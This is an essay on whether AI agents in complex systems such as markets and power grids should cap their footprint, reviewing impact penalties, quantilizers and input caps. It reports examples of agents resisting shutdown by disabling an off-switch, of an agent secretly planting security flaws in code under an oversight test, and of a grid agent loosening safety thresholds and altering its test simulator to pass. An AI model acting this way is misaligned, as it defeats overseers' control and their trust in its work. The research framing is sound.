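# Should capable AI agents cap their own footprint in complex systems they cannot model?

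## The question and the argument for a cap

An AI agent is an AI system that chooses and carries out a sequence of actions with little human direction. Companies are beginning to use such agents in financial markets, power grids and online information systems, where many participants react to one another and a large action can have effects that nobody foresaw. Some people therefore propose that agents should limit the scale of their actions in these systems, however capable they become.

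Suppose an agent sells shares for a pension fund. It has placed thousands of orders in one company's stock, the largest for 100,000 shares, or about 1% of a day's trading. Its model fits that record well. In the model, an order for 100,000 shares lowers the price by 0.2%, and the fall grows with the square root of the order's size. The fund now wants to sell 4 million shares by the close, which the model predicts will lower the price by about 1.3%. But many other holders may have told their brokers to sell automatically if the price drops by 1%. None of the agent's past orders moved the price that far, so it can't tell from its record whether those instructions exist. If they don't, the fund pays somewhat more to trade, but if they do, its order sets off a wave of selling and the agent has no basis for estimating where the price will stop.

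A stock market is a complex system, meaning a system of many interacting parts whose feedback makes the whole hard to predict from the parts. Feedback occurs when an effect acts on its own cause, as when falling prices force sales that lower prices further. A cascade is a chain of failures or reactions in which each one sets off others. In a power grid, a cascade can start when an overloaded line disconnects and its current shifts to neighbouring lines, which then overload. An agent's footprint is the scale at which it acts on a system, counting all its copies. Forty copies that each sell 100,000 shares therefore have the same footprint as one agent that sells 4 million. A cap is a limit on footprint, set by the agent or someone else.

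In most established markets, agents do not yet trade on anything like this scale. Breeden (2026), in *Agents of change*, a speech for the Bank of England, reported that trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk operational tasks such as research, and warned that this "could change quickly". St. Clair (2026), in *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts*, reported in November that human traders expect a slower shift and think the risk of rogue agents and the value of personal relationships will keep them in work for a while. Markets that set prices by formula, common in cryptocurrency, may be further along. Zheng (2026), in *Agentic AI in Automated Markets*, starts from the observation that these markets increasingly host agents that learn and trade on their own. In power grids, software already bids batteries into electricity markets and schedules flexible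 loads such as car chargers, and the French transmission operator RTE has run contests in which learning agents operate a simulated network.

### Why greater capability does not remove the difficulty

Part of the pension fund's problem is a shortage of intelligence, which better agents will make up. But several obstacles to prediction have little to do with how clever the forecaster is.

Chaotic systems amplify small errors exponentially. An error of size δ₀ in measuring the starting state grows after time t to roughly δ₀e^(λt), where λ, the largest Lyapunov exponent, is the rate of growth. The forecast becomes useless once the error reaches some tolerable maximum Δ, and solving for t gives the horizon:

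t = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ₀)

*Physics of complex systems* (2022) calls 1/λ the Lyapunov time and uses it as a prediction horizon. The time over which a forecast stays useful grows only with the logarithm of measurement precision. If errors double every two days, λ is about 0.35 per day, and a thousandfold better measurement extends the forecast by ten doublings, or about 20 days. Another thousandfold improvement adds another 20 days.

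The formula overstates how much extra precision helps in forecasting the real atmosphere. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, ran physics-based weather models from starting states that differed by smaller and smaller amounts. The smallest differences grew fastest, by orders of magnitude within a day or two, so each gain in precision extended the forecast horizon by less than the one before. Meteorologists call this the butterfly effect, and it limits how far ahead the weather can be forecast, however precise the measurements. For markets the formula is only an analogy, because economists have searched price records for this strict kind of chaos without a settled result.

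In markets and other social systems, unlike in weather, a forecast can change the outcome it predicts. The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that people would act on any economic forecast with enough authority and so invalidate it. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) sets out the reply that Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon gave in 1954. Let R(ŷ) be the outcome after someone publishes the prediction ŷ, with both confined to a fixed range. If R is continuous, so that a small change in the prediction never makes the outcome jump, at least one prediction satisfies ŷ = R(ŷ) and comes true after publication.

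A trading agent need not publish its forecasts, but it acts on them, and a large enough order works like an announcement. The 1954 result then helps only where responses are continuous. In a cascade they jump, because a power line either disconnects or stays in service. Even where a self-consistent forecast exists, the agent still has to find it. Suppose each unit of change in the forecast moves the outcome by b units. If the agent keeps revising its forecast to match the latest outcome, its error is multiplied by b each round. The error shrinks if b is between −1 and 1 and grows if b is outside that range. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a general version for machine learning, in which repeated retraining is guaranteed to settle only if the model's influence on its own data is weak enough. A small trader's b is close to zero, but as an agent grows, its b can move outside the range in which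 its forecasts converge.

Size also gives an agent an advantage that Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call steering. With enough influence, the agent can push the system towards a state in which its prediction holds. A large buyer, for example, can make its forecast of a higher price come true. But it can be right about the price without knowing how everyone else will respond to it.

In his 1976 essay *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, the economist Robert Lucas made a related argument about governments. The economic models of his day used a fixed function to predict next year's economy from this year's economy, the government's policy and random shocks. Lucas argued that the function itself changes with policy, because it sums up decisions that people make in light of the policy they expect. In past data, high inflation went with low unemployment. If a government tried to exploit this pattern with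 permanent inflation, workers and firms would come to expect the inflation, and the pattern would break down. A model could therefore forecast the next quarter well and still provide "no useful information" about a new policy. Econometricians disagree about how large the effect is in practice. But an agent that places an order forty times larger than any before it is also adopting a new policy, and other traders may not respond as they did to earlier orders.

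They also have good reasons to hide those rules. A trader who reveals a large sell order invites others to sell first, so traders conceal their plans. If an agent gets better at detecting those plans, its rivals may get better at concealing them. AI participants may be harder to read than human ones. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, point out that the goals of today's agents are opaque, that operators add instructions that outsiders generally cannot see, and that slight differences in behaviour can grow once many agents interact. Zheng describes agents trained in a common environment with different reward functions. Those rewarded for following the herd produced the most frequent but shortest episodes of market stress, while those rewarded for manipulation produced the fewest but most persistent. An agent that cannot tell which kind it is trading against does not know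 which pattern to prepare for.

The last obstacle is that nobody has data on actions of unprecedented size, which is the problem the pension fund's agent met at the start. A thoughtful agent would suspect that automatic sell instructions exist, but it could not work out from its record how many there are or at what prices they trigger.

### What better forecasting can change

A cap is a stopgap if nobody has modelled the system yet, and it should rise as the models improve. If nobody can model the system, the cap is permanent.

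Neural networks trained on about 40 years of weather records now outperform the best physics-based models on many measures, although by one estimate, forecasting the weather from past data alone would take 10³⁰ years of records. Hassanzadeh and colleagues attribute much of this success to coarse training data, which leave out small, fast processes. The networks learn the average influence of those processes on large weather patterns without the rapid error growth that the processes cause. In a simplified chaotic system, networks trained on every detail forecast the large-scale variables about seven times worse than networks trained on coarse data. An agent might likewise predict a market's overall movement without modelling each trader in it.

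The conventional limit on weather forecasts may not be final either. In *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (2025), researchers used machine learning to adjust the starting conditions of past forecasts and obtained skilful results to at least 33 days, more than twice that limit. But the weather they were forecasting had already happened, and the adjustments helped less in a second, independent model. The result is therefore better evidence of how far ahead weather could be predicted in principle than of how far ahead forecasters can predict it today.

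Two weaknesses of these weather models would also be a problem for an agent that must decide how far to trust itself. The models struggle with "gray swans", extremes without precedent in the record, although they can sometimes learn from similar events in other regions. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026) tested four recent models and found that they fail to capture the rapid early growth of very small errors. An agent that used such a model to work out its own prediction horizon could therefore overestimate it.

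Other obstacles may also shrink. Agents can learn from simulations, from other markets and from placing gradually larger orders. Hidden strategies might be less of a problem if agents could read each other's source code before acting, which Hadfield and Koh discuss as a new way to make commitments. The combination of fast error growth and opponents who adapt to whatever the agent learns seems hardest to remove.

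AI systems have become very good at ordinary forecasting questions, such as how many cars a company will deliver in a quarter. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots on the forecasting site Metaculus. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a gap too small to distinguish from chance (p = 0.935). The lead was 20.03 points in the second quarter of 2025 and 1.25 in spring 2026. Four of the ten professionals still outscored every individual bot. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs a separate benchmark comparing AI models with people who have outstanding forecasting records, reached a similar judgement in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

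But an agent about to place an order needs to know what will follow *if* it sells 4 million shares. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that when the institute tested such conditional questions about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on them than on ordinary ones, and that experts there think the systems still trail the best human forecasters. Even a good conditional forecast may not be enough. Prices often fall after large sales partly because the sellers had bad news, so an agent can predict the fall correctly without knowing how much of it the sale itself caused. To measure skill at causal questions, the institute is using *Freeciv*, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and compare the outcomes. There are no published results yet on how well AI systems do. So far, then, AI systems have progressed most on the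 kind of forecasting that Lucas thought uninformative about new policies.

### The argument in six premises

The case for a cap does not require that agents be malicious or badly designed. It runs as follows.

- P1. An agent in a complex system cannot predict the effects of its large actions.
- P2. Effects that it does not predict are harmful on balance, and the harm grows faster than the scale of the action.
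- P3. Nobody can undo some of these harms.
- P4. An agent can observe and obey a cap on its footprint without the model of the system that it lacks.
- P5. A cap on each agent limits the total footprint of all agents.
- P6. The harm that the cap avoids exceeds the benefit that it gives up.

Therefore agents should keep their footprint in complex systems below a cap.

P1 alone would not justify a cap, since an unpredicted effect may turn out to be good. The argument therefore also needs the first half of P2. The second half is the reason to limit *size* in particular. Suppose that harm grows with the square of an order's size. One sale of 4 million shares then does 1,600 times the harm of a sale of 100,000, whereas forty separate sales of 100,000, with time for the market to recover between them, do only 40 times the harm. If harm grew only in proportion to size, splitting the order would achieve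 nothing, and a cap would reduce harm only by reducing activity.

P3 is meant to rule out the usual remedy for ignorance, which is to try something, watch what happens and correct it. If every harm were reversible, an agent could accept early mistakes, learn from them and work up to larger actions. A supporter of caps could drop P3 and still have an argument, but it would be an ordinary weighing of harms against benefits and would depend much more on P6.

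The practical appeal of a cap comes from P4. An agent that does not know what would destabilise the market cannot use an instruction to avoid destabilising it, but it can follow an instruction to sell no more than 100,000 shares in a day just by counting. P4 does assume that some quantity is both simple enough for the agent to measure and closely enough tied to harm to be worth limiting.

P5 extends the reasoning from one agent to the whole system. This is easy to accept when there are few agents and they act independently, but harder if a thousand agents, each under its own cap, might sell at the same time.

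P6 is the premise that capping an agent's actions below the scale it would otherwise choose reduces expected harm by more than it reduces expected benefit. This is hard to reconcile with P1, because it seems to require an estimate of harm that the agent cannot make. A defender of the cap can reply that P6 concerns a rule covering many actions. Someone could estimate the rule's effects on harm and benefit from the record of past large trades, blackouts and other failures, even though neither they nor the agent could predict what the next large order will do.

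## What counts as an agent's footprint and how it can be measured

P4 requires a quantity that an agent can measure without a model of the system and that has some relation to harm. A designer could limit the agent's inputs to the system, such as the shares it sells, the megawatts it switches or the messages it sends. The designer could instead limit the agent's effects, such as how far a price moves or how many homes lose power. A third option is to limit how hard the agent optimises, meaning how strongly it favours whichever action scores best on its goal.

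Boddy and Joseph (2025), in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, propose limiting agency, which they break down into how rigid an agent's preferences are, how independently it operates and how persistently it pursues a goal. But an agent that scores low on all three can still carry out an instruction to sell 4 million shares, so limiting agency does little to limit footprint.

### Limits on effects

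People care about effects more than inputs, and the early research tried to measure effects directly, using impact measures. An impact measure is a formula that scores how much an action changes the world compared with a baseline, usually what would have happened if the agent had done nothing.

Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, wanted to be able to give a powerful AI a crude goal, such as filtering spam, without listing everything it must not do along the way. They proposed that the AI should maximise

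U = u − μR

where u scores success at the task, R is a penalty for impact and μ sets the weight of the penalty. They put an upper bound on u and none on R, so that success at the task can never pay for an unlimited impact.

To calculate R, they compared the world in which someone switches the AI on with the world in which it stays off. They described each world by a list of millions or billions of varied facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the brightness of the night at the South Pole and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. In one version, R is the largest difference that switching on the AI makes to the probability of any combination of these facts. The individual facts need not matter to anyone, because an AI that set out to reshape the world would struggle to avoid changing some of them.

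Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, replaced the list of facts with the states that the agent could still bring about. Let R(x; y) measure how easily the agent can get from state x to state y. It equals 1 if the agent is already there, shrinks as the number of steps grows and falls to 0 if the agent can never get there. If the agent is in state s and the baseline is s′, the penalty is the average loss of reachability over all states x:

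d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) Σ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

An older measure depended only on whether the agent could return to the baseline, so it gave the same maximum penalty for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred. The average grows with the damage. Since the penalty is a deduction from the agent's reward and not a ban, an agent told to make an omelette can still break eggs.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, generalised this idea from states to goals, in a method they called attainable utility preservation. The designer supplies a set of auxiliary goals besides the agent's real one. Q_i(s, a) is the most that the agent can expect to achieve on auxiliary goal i if it takes action a in state s and then pursues that goal as well as it can. With ∅ for doing nothing, the penalty is

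PENALTY(s, a) = Σ |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)|

The agent divides this by the sum of the Q_i(s, ∅), multiplies it by a weight λ and subtracts the result from its reward.

Suppose the pension fund's agent has three auxiliary goals, each scored from 0 to 100: to hold as much cash as possible at the end of the month, to own as large a stake in the company as possible, and to get good prices for the fund's other shares. The table gives invented values for the highest score the agent could achieve on each goal after each action.

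| Auxiliary goal | Sell nothing | Sell 100,000 | Sell 4 million, no automatic selling follows | Sell 4 million, automatic selling follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash | 80 | 80 | 85 | 35 |
| Stake in the company | 90 | 89 | 70 | 100 |
| Prices for other shares | 70 | 70 | 69 | 29 |
| **Penalty** | **0** | **1** | **26** | **96** |

The scores for selling nothing add up to 240. With λ = 1, the penalty for the large sale is therefore 26/240, or about 0.11, if no automatic selling follows, and 96/240, or 0.40, if it does. If completing the sale earns a reward of 0.2, the agent should sell in the first case and hold back in the second. The penalty is much larger when the market crashes, even though none of the three goals mentions market stability.

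The stake goal adds 10 points to the last penalty even though the crash makes the company's shares cheaper to buy back. Turner and colleagues counted gains as well as losses so that agents would be penalized for resisting shutdown. An agent that disables its off-switch becomes better able to achieve almost any goal, and if the formula counted only losses, the agent would incur no penalty for this.

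Turner and colleagues tested the method in small grid worlds, where an agent had to reach a goal square without wedging a crate into a corner or bumping into a pacing human. They drew the auxiliary goals at random, and as few as five produced cautious behaviour. This supports their idea that actions which damage one goal tend to damage many others, so a designer can protect things nobody thought to list. It is unclear whether the idea extends to markets or power grids, because the agents in these tests had five possible moves and at most 20 time steps.

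### The choice of baseline

The simplest baseline is the state of the world when the agent starts. Krakovna and colleagues showed the problem with this baseline in a simulated restaurant where a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry customer. Once the customer eats the sushi, nobody can restore the starting state, so an agent with this baseline takes the sushi off the belt first. In a market, the same baseline would penalise a trading agent for price changes that other people caused, which would give the agent a reason to trade against those changes.

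A better baseline is the world as it would be if the agent had never acted, but this gives the agent a reason to undo its own good work. In another of their tests, the agent earns a reward for rescuing a vase from the end of a conveyor belt. Without the agent, the vase would break, so it counts as a deviation for as long as it stays intact. The agent collects its reward and then puts the vase back on the belt. Similarly, an agent that prevented a blackout would incur a penalty for every minute the lights stayed on, and could end the penalty by turning them off.

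Turner and colleagues therefore compared each action with doing nothing at that step, given everything the agent had already done. The agent is then penalised for the rescue only once, when it earns the reward, and gains nothing by reversing it. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) still uses this stepwise baseline but penalises only changes for the worse, so it loses the protection against agents that resist shutdown.

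The stepwise baseline can miss delayed effects. If the agent puts a vase on the belt and the vase breaks two steps later, the broken vase is by then part of the baseline. To catch the damage, the agent has to project forward from the moment it acts and compare what would happen if it acted with what would happen if it didn't. An order that triggers automatic selling a minute later poses the same problem.

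Doing nothing may also be a poor standard of safety. An agent that stops halfway through a pair of offsetting trades leaves a fund exposed, and one that stops charging and discharging a grid's batteries can disturb the grid. Chen (2026), in *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents*, proposes a separate default for each kind of action, such as a simulated trade instead of a real one, or a saved draft instead of a sent email. A contract fixes these defaults in advance, so whoever runs the agent cannot pick a comparison that makes its actions look harmless.

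### Why an impact measure needs a model

In a chaotic system, almost every action eventually changes almost everything. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine an AI that makes breakfast for a capricious voter on the day of a very close election. Because the voter ate apricots instead of biscuits, Alice wins instead of Bob. Judged by what happened, the breakfast had an enormous impact. If an AI's footprint were measured this way, a cap on it would rule out almost every action, including making breakfast.

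Armstrong and Levinstein avoid this by comparing probabilities from before the AI acts. If the AI cannot tell which breakfast favours which candidate, Alice's chance of winning is the same with apricots as with biscuits, and the penalty is zero. In a footnote, they count this as an advantage. An AI that struggles to predict something will assign it similar probabilities with and without its action, which helps to separate small accidental effects from the large deliberate ones they wanted to prevent.

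This is a serious flaw for an agent in a complex system. The pension fund worries about accidental effects that the agent fails to predict, and this kind of impact measure gives them a low score. Suppose that the large order would raise the chance of a crash from 1% to 20%, but the agent's model contains no automatic sell instructions. The agent calculates a 1% chance either way and finds no impact on crashes, so the gap in its model makes the order look safer than it is.

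The penalty may not rise even if the agent suspects the danger. Suppose the agent in the table gives a 10% probability to the wave of selling. Its expected score for cash becomes 0.9 × 85 + 0.1 × 35 = 80, the same as if it sold nothing. The expected score for the stake is 73 and for the other shares 65, which differ from the baseline by 17 and 5. The total penalty falls to 22, from 26 when the agent was certain that nothing would go wrong, because gains in one case cancel losses in the other before the formula takes the absolute value. A designer could take the absolute value separately in each case and then average, which gives 0.9 × 26 + 0.1 × 96 = 33, but the agent would still have to think of the crash and give it a probability.

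The grid-world experiments show how much these measures rely on prediction. Turner and colleagues gave all their planning agents perfect models of the environment, which the agents used to project an action's effects nine steps ahead. The version that learned without a model failed a test in which the agent is shut down unless it disables an off-switch within two steps. It compared acting with not acting over a single step, which was too short to include the shutdown, so the penalty for disabling the switch was too small. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, reviewed the proposals up to that point and concluded that a formal definition of low impact remained elusive, especially one an AI could use.

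Since then, research has moved to agents built on language models. According to *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), researchers have mostly studied these agents' side effects through testing, for example by replacing real tools with simulated ones so that a risky action does no damage. Such tests can show that an agent is careless with files or payments, but they can show a market cascade only if the simulation includes the other traders.

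Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, bring the penalty of Turner and colleagues to these agents and replace the Q-values with scores from a panel of overseers, which can be smaller language models. An action's penalty is the sum of the differences between each overseer's score for it and the same overseer's score for a safe default. The weight λ adjusts itself as the agent works:

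λ(next) = λ + η(loss − α)

Here α is the rate of harm the designer will accept, and η sets how fast λ adjusts. With α = 5%, an action that causes a loss of 1 raises λ by 19 times as much as a harmless action lowers it. Overman and Bayati prove that the average loss ends up at or below α even if an adversary chooses the situations, provided the default action is safe and the overseers score every other action at least slightly differently from it.

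They tested this on 300 programming tasks. About half the time, the agent had secret instructions to hide a security flaw in its most thorough solution. Flawed code got through in 55% of tasks without the penalty and in 5.0% with a target of 5%. But at that target the agent solved only 14.3% of the tasks, compared with 29.0% without the penalty and 12.0% when it always took the default.

This comes closer to what P4 needs, since the agent can learn how cautious to be without modelling why its actions cause harm. However, it needs to observe harm often and soon. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that a guarantee about long-run averages is poorly suited to extremely rare catastrophes. In a market that has been quiet for a year, every harmless trade would lower λ a little, so the agent would be least cautious just before the first crash.

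Chen's proposal explicitly requires a model. Each action uses up an amount of the agent's budget equal to the risk of loss if the agent goes ahead minus the risk if it takes the default. To estimate the two risks, Chen calls for a simulator, a causal model of the world or statistical estimates from past records. When exact figures would take too long, the agent can use a cautious upper bound and proceed only if the bound fits within its remaining budget. But the pension fund's agent has no valid upper bound on the damage from an unprecedented order.

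### Limits on optimisation

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New paper* (2015) introduced the quantilizer, researcher Jessica Taylor's proposal for limiting harm without measuring it. A quantilizer starts from a distribution of ordinary actions, such as those a human in the same job might take, weighted by how likely each one is. It ranks these actions by how well it expects them to serve its goal, then picks at random from the top fraction q. With q = 1 it imitates ordinary behaviour, and as q approaches zero it picks the best action an ordinary person might conceivably take.

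Choosing from the top fraction q makes any given action at most 1/q times as likely as it is in ordinary behaviour. Expected harm is the sum, over all actions, of each action's probability times its harm. If no action has negative harm, this sum can therefore also grow by at most a factor of 1/q:

expected harm of the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected harm of ordinary behaviour

If ordinary trading has a one-in-a-million chance per day of setting off a crash, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 has at most a one-in-10,000 chance per day. To rely on this limit, people need to know that ordinary behavior seldom causes disasters, but not which actions are dangerous or why. For an established market, they can estimate how often disasters happen from the record. *When to use quantilization* restates Taylor's proof that no other strategy offers a better guarantee of this kind for the same expected gain.

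The guarantee still allows a one in 10,000 chance of disaster per day, or about 3.6% per year, compared with 0.04% per year for ordinary trading. The bound also covers only one choice at a time. If a disaster requires three particular actions in a row, and the agent draws each one separately with q = 0.01, the sequence can become 100³, or a million, times as likely as in ordinary behaviour. MIRI reports that quantilizers do badly in repeated decisions of this sort, which make up nearly all of trading.

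Feedback causes another problem, because unpredicted effects can be good as well as bad. Suppose half of all ordinary trades calm the market slightly and the other half unsettle it by the same amount, so their average harm is zero. The trades that look most profitable might all come from the unsettling half. The quantilizer would then do harm, even though Taylor's bound, 1/q times the average harm, is zero. The bound holds only if it counts the harm from unsettling trades without subtracting the benefits of calming ones, and this gross harm may already be large. The essay *when to use quantilization* concludes that if hidden effects can be arbitrarily large in both directions, only exact imitation of ordinary behaviour has any guarantee.

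Choosing q is also difficult. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an analysis of agents that are part of the world they act on, objects that adjusting q to improve performance also increases risk, until the system fails, possibly without warning. Armstrong and Levinstein raised the same worry about μ: a designer who lowers it step by step might go from an AI that does nothing to one that does something dangerous without finding a useful setting in between. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) argues that quantilizers sacrifice too much for the safety they provide, because they restrict planning everywhere, even where there is no danger.

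A quantilizer would in effect cap the pension fund agent's inputs, with the limit set by the record of ordinary trading. If ordinary traders never sell more than 500,000 shares of the company in a day, the agent won't either, and it doesn't need a model of automatic selling to comply. If they sell more than that on one day in a thousand, the agent may do so on up to one day in ten when q is 0.01, because a quantilizer can make an action up to 1/q times as likely as it is in ordinary behaviour.

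### Theorems in favour of a constraint

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy examined when limiting an agent's capabilities improves the outcome in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (March 2026). In their setup, a designer has true preferences r*, which score each outcome between −1 and 1. The designer cannot write these down exactly, so the agent receives an approximation r̂. The agent knows its environment, including how likely each outcome is under each possible policy, and chooses the policy that does best according to r̂. The objective is consequentialist because it scores outcomes and ignores how the agent brings them about.

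They compare the agent's performance with two reference points. The contemporary value, V₀, is the best a policy can achieve without using information about the environment or the designer's preferences. The primordial value, V̄, is the best expected result of skilfully pursuing a goal unrelated to those preferences. They assume that V̄ is far below V₀, because a random policy achieves little of any kind, whereas a capable agent with an arbitrary goal may rearrange the world. Performance below a safety threshold V†, set between the two values, counts as catastrophic.

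Their first theorem gives the minimum information about r* that r̂ must contain if the agent is to stay above the threshold:

information in bits ≥ (1/p) × D(V† ‖ V̄ + σ̄/2)

Here p is the probability that a capable agent could bring about the most attainable single outcome, averaged over environments. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how different two probabilities are, and σ̄ is the spread of results around V̄. Suppose V† is 0.5, V̄ + σ̄/2 is 0.001 and p is one in a billion. Then D is about 4 bits, and the designer has to supply at least 4 billion bits, or half a gigabyte.

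Half a gigabyte would be manageable, but Marklund and colleagues expect the requirement to be far larger in practice. They suggest that describing a single safe outcome for a software agent might take terabytes, and that the designer would need millions or billions of such outcomes in reserve because most would prove unattainable. These sizes are illustrations, and the theorem assumes that knowing the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of any other. A second theorem relaxes this assumption by letting groups of similar outcomes share a value. Marklund and colleagues argue that the requirement would still be very large. However, real preferences may have more structure than either theorem allows.

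The third theorem, which they call Goldilocks' Law, concerns an agent that has to stay close to a safe starting policy. It chooses its probabilities P over policies to maximise

λ × (expected score on r̂) − D(P ‖ P₀)

where P₀ spreads its probability evenly over the best uninformed policies. A small λ keeps the agent near P₀, and a large λ lets it chase its score. The theorem states that, however few bits the designer can supply, there is some r̂ within that allowance and some λ above zero for which the agent does better than V₀. The only condition is that the best uninformed policies sometimes differ in how well they turn out. With too little information, the unconstrained agent falls below the safety threshold, so the right constraint beats both no constraint and an agent that contributes nothing.

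This covers a different danger than P6 does, so it doesn't prove P6. Marklund and colleagues describe a competent agent with the wrong goal, such as a software agent that an electricity company rewards for reducing the number of outages. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, then alters the simulator so that its code still passes the tests. It succeeds because it has a very good model of the grid's software. The pension fund's agent has a good goal, a fair price and an orderly market, but it causes a crash because its model leaves out the sell instructions.

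The difference affects what a constraint should do. Marklund and colleagues treat ignorance as safe, because an agent that acts at random would struggle to get any change accepted, let alone a disastrous one. But once a broker has given an agent permission to sell 4 million shares, the agent needs no skill to do damage. They also point out that common ways of constraining AI systems, such as stopping training early, can be understood as limits on what the agent learns about its environment, which would make the pension fund's problem worse. The value of staying close to behaviour already known to be safe still carries over, but the theorem proves only that a good λ exists. It doesn't show how to calculate how close to stay or how much the agent would gain.

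In November, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy revised their definition of catastrophe in a way that bears on the baseline problem. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) uses two reference points. The upper one is the value of the world if nobody deploys the agent. The lower one, called the orthogonal value, is the value of a simple course of events unrelated to what people want, such as a random arrangement of matter. The degree of catastrophe is how far the agent moves the world from the upper value towards the lower. If they are 100 and 0, an agent that leaves the world at 70 has caused a loss of 30% of the difference. Improvements never count as harm under this definition, so the agent has no reason to undo a rescue. The definition can help researchers state what a cap should prevent, but an agent could not use it as a limit because the calculation requires both the designer's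 true preferences and the agent's actual effects.

### Limits on inputs

An input cap is the natural reading of P4, because the agent only has to count, and its broker and the exchange can check the count. But the count must also relate to harm.

An action's size is only loosely related to its effect. The pension fund's usual maximum order of 100,000 shares is 1% of a day's trading in one company, but in a smaller company that trades 200,000 shares a day, it would be half of a day's trading. If the agent's square-root rule applies to an order's share of daily trading, the smaller company's price would fall by about 1.4%, enough to trigger instructions set at 1%. Location matters in other systems too. Switching off 10 megawatts is trivial at one point in a grid and serious next to an overloaded line, and one message to a well-connected person can spread further than a thousand messages to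 strangers.

An obvious improvement is to set the cap as a share of something that reflects the size of the system, such as current trading volume. But the agent may move that quantity itself. Suppose it may sell up to a fraction a of the hourly volume, which would be V without it, and each share it sells generates k shares of trading in total, including its own sale and the trades of others who react. If it sells as much as the rule allows, its sales S satisfy S = a(V + kS), so that

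S = aV/(1 − ak)

With a limit of 10% and a normal volume of one million shares an hour, the agent can sell about 111,000 shares an hour if nobody reacts, which means k is 1. If each share it sells generates five shares of trading in total, it can sell 200,000. At ten, the formula has no finite solution, because each sale creates enough volume to permit another and the cap no longer limits how much the agent sells. The product ak plays the same role here as b did when the agent tried to forecast its own effects. A large seller used a cap of this kind during the US market crash of May 2010.

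The agent could base its limit on the average trading volume over the past month, which today's trading barely affects. But that average would be out of date on a day when buyers disappear. A safer rule is to calculate one limit from the past month's volume and another from the current hour's, and use the lower one. The limit then falls when volume drops sharply, and the agent's own sales can never push it above the monthly limit.

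Input caps also leave gaps that impact measures were meant to close. An agent with a limit on share sales could sell futures instead, or persuade other investors to sell. Armstrong and Levinstein chose their billions of facts so that an AI would find no unguarded way to have a large impact. A list of capped inputs covers only the methods its author thought of, and the caps have to apply to the combined total across all the agent's copies and accounts.

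Chen's framework is a partial remedy for splitting. It adds up an agent's exposure E within a boundary, such as one company's trades in one asset over a set period, and charges each action for the increase it causes in a function Φ(E). The intermediate terms cancel, so the total charge depends only on where the exposure starts and ends. If Φ is the square of exposure, measured in units of 100,000 shares, a single sale of 4 million shares incurs a charge of 1,600. Forty sales of 100,000 incur charges of 1, 3, 5 and so on up to 79, which also total 1,600. But the result holds only inside the boundary, so an agent that opens a new account or acts through an intermediary escapes the charge unless the rules count those trades together.

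If the period is so long that the market recovers between the forty sales, a charge of 1,600 is far too high. If it is too short, the agent can resume selling before buyers return. Choosing the period therefore requires knowing roughly how long recovery takes. Choosing the unit, the size of the cap and any stricter treatment of irreversible actions also requires rough knowledge of the system. So P4 is true only of the agent, which can obey an input cap without a model, while whoever designs the cap needs at least a crude one.

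A crude model is much easier to get than the forecast an impact measure requires. The designer can study thousands of past trades without time pressure, whereas the agent has to predict what one unprecedented order will do in the next few minutes. Impact measures are still useful alongside an input cap, because the agent can estimate each order's impact and use the estimate to sell less than the cap allows, but never more. The fund then misses some trades when the estimate is too high, and if it is too low, the input cap is the only protection left.

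## Whether unpredicted effects are harmful and grow faster than scale

The pension fund's order could set off a wave of automatic selling, but it could also attract buyers who had been waiting for a lower price. P2 is therefore justified only if there is a reason to expect more harm than benefit from such unpredicted effects, and a separate reason to expect the harm to grow faster than the size of the order.

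### Whether surprises cancel out

Philosophers call the first problem cluelessness, which means having no idea which of two actions will turn out better. James Lenman used it in 2000 to argue against the view that whether an action is right depends only on its consequences. Greaves illustrates it in *Cluelessness* (2016) with someone who stops to help an old lady across the road. The delay alters a few strangers' journeys home, one of them conceives a different child as a result, and what that child goes on to do will probably matter more than helping the old lady.

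Greaves argues that the actual effects of an action do not cancel out in the long run, contrary to what some philosophers say about remote effects like these. If an action has n independent effects, each equally likely to add or subtract one unit of value, the total behaves like a random walk. Its average distance from zero grows with √n, so a hundred times as many effects make that distance about ten times as large.

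*Expected* effects can cancel, however. For every story in which helping the old lady leads to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, there is an equally plausible story in which walking past her does. Someone who gives both stories the same probability can ignore them and decide based on the effects she can foresee. Lenman rejected this reply because it relies on the principle of indifference, the rule that possibilities deserve equal probability when no evidence favours any of them. The rule gives contradictory answers when the possibilities can be listed in different ways. For example, it gives a book of unknown colour a one-half probability of being red if the options are red and not red, but one quarter if they are red, blue, green and any other colour. Greaves replies that the rule can fail in general and still hold in clear cases, such as the two dictator stories.

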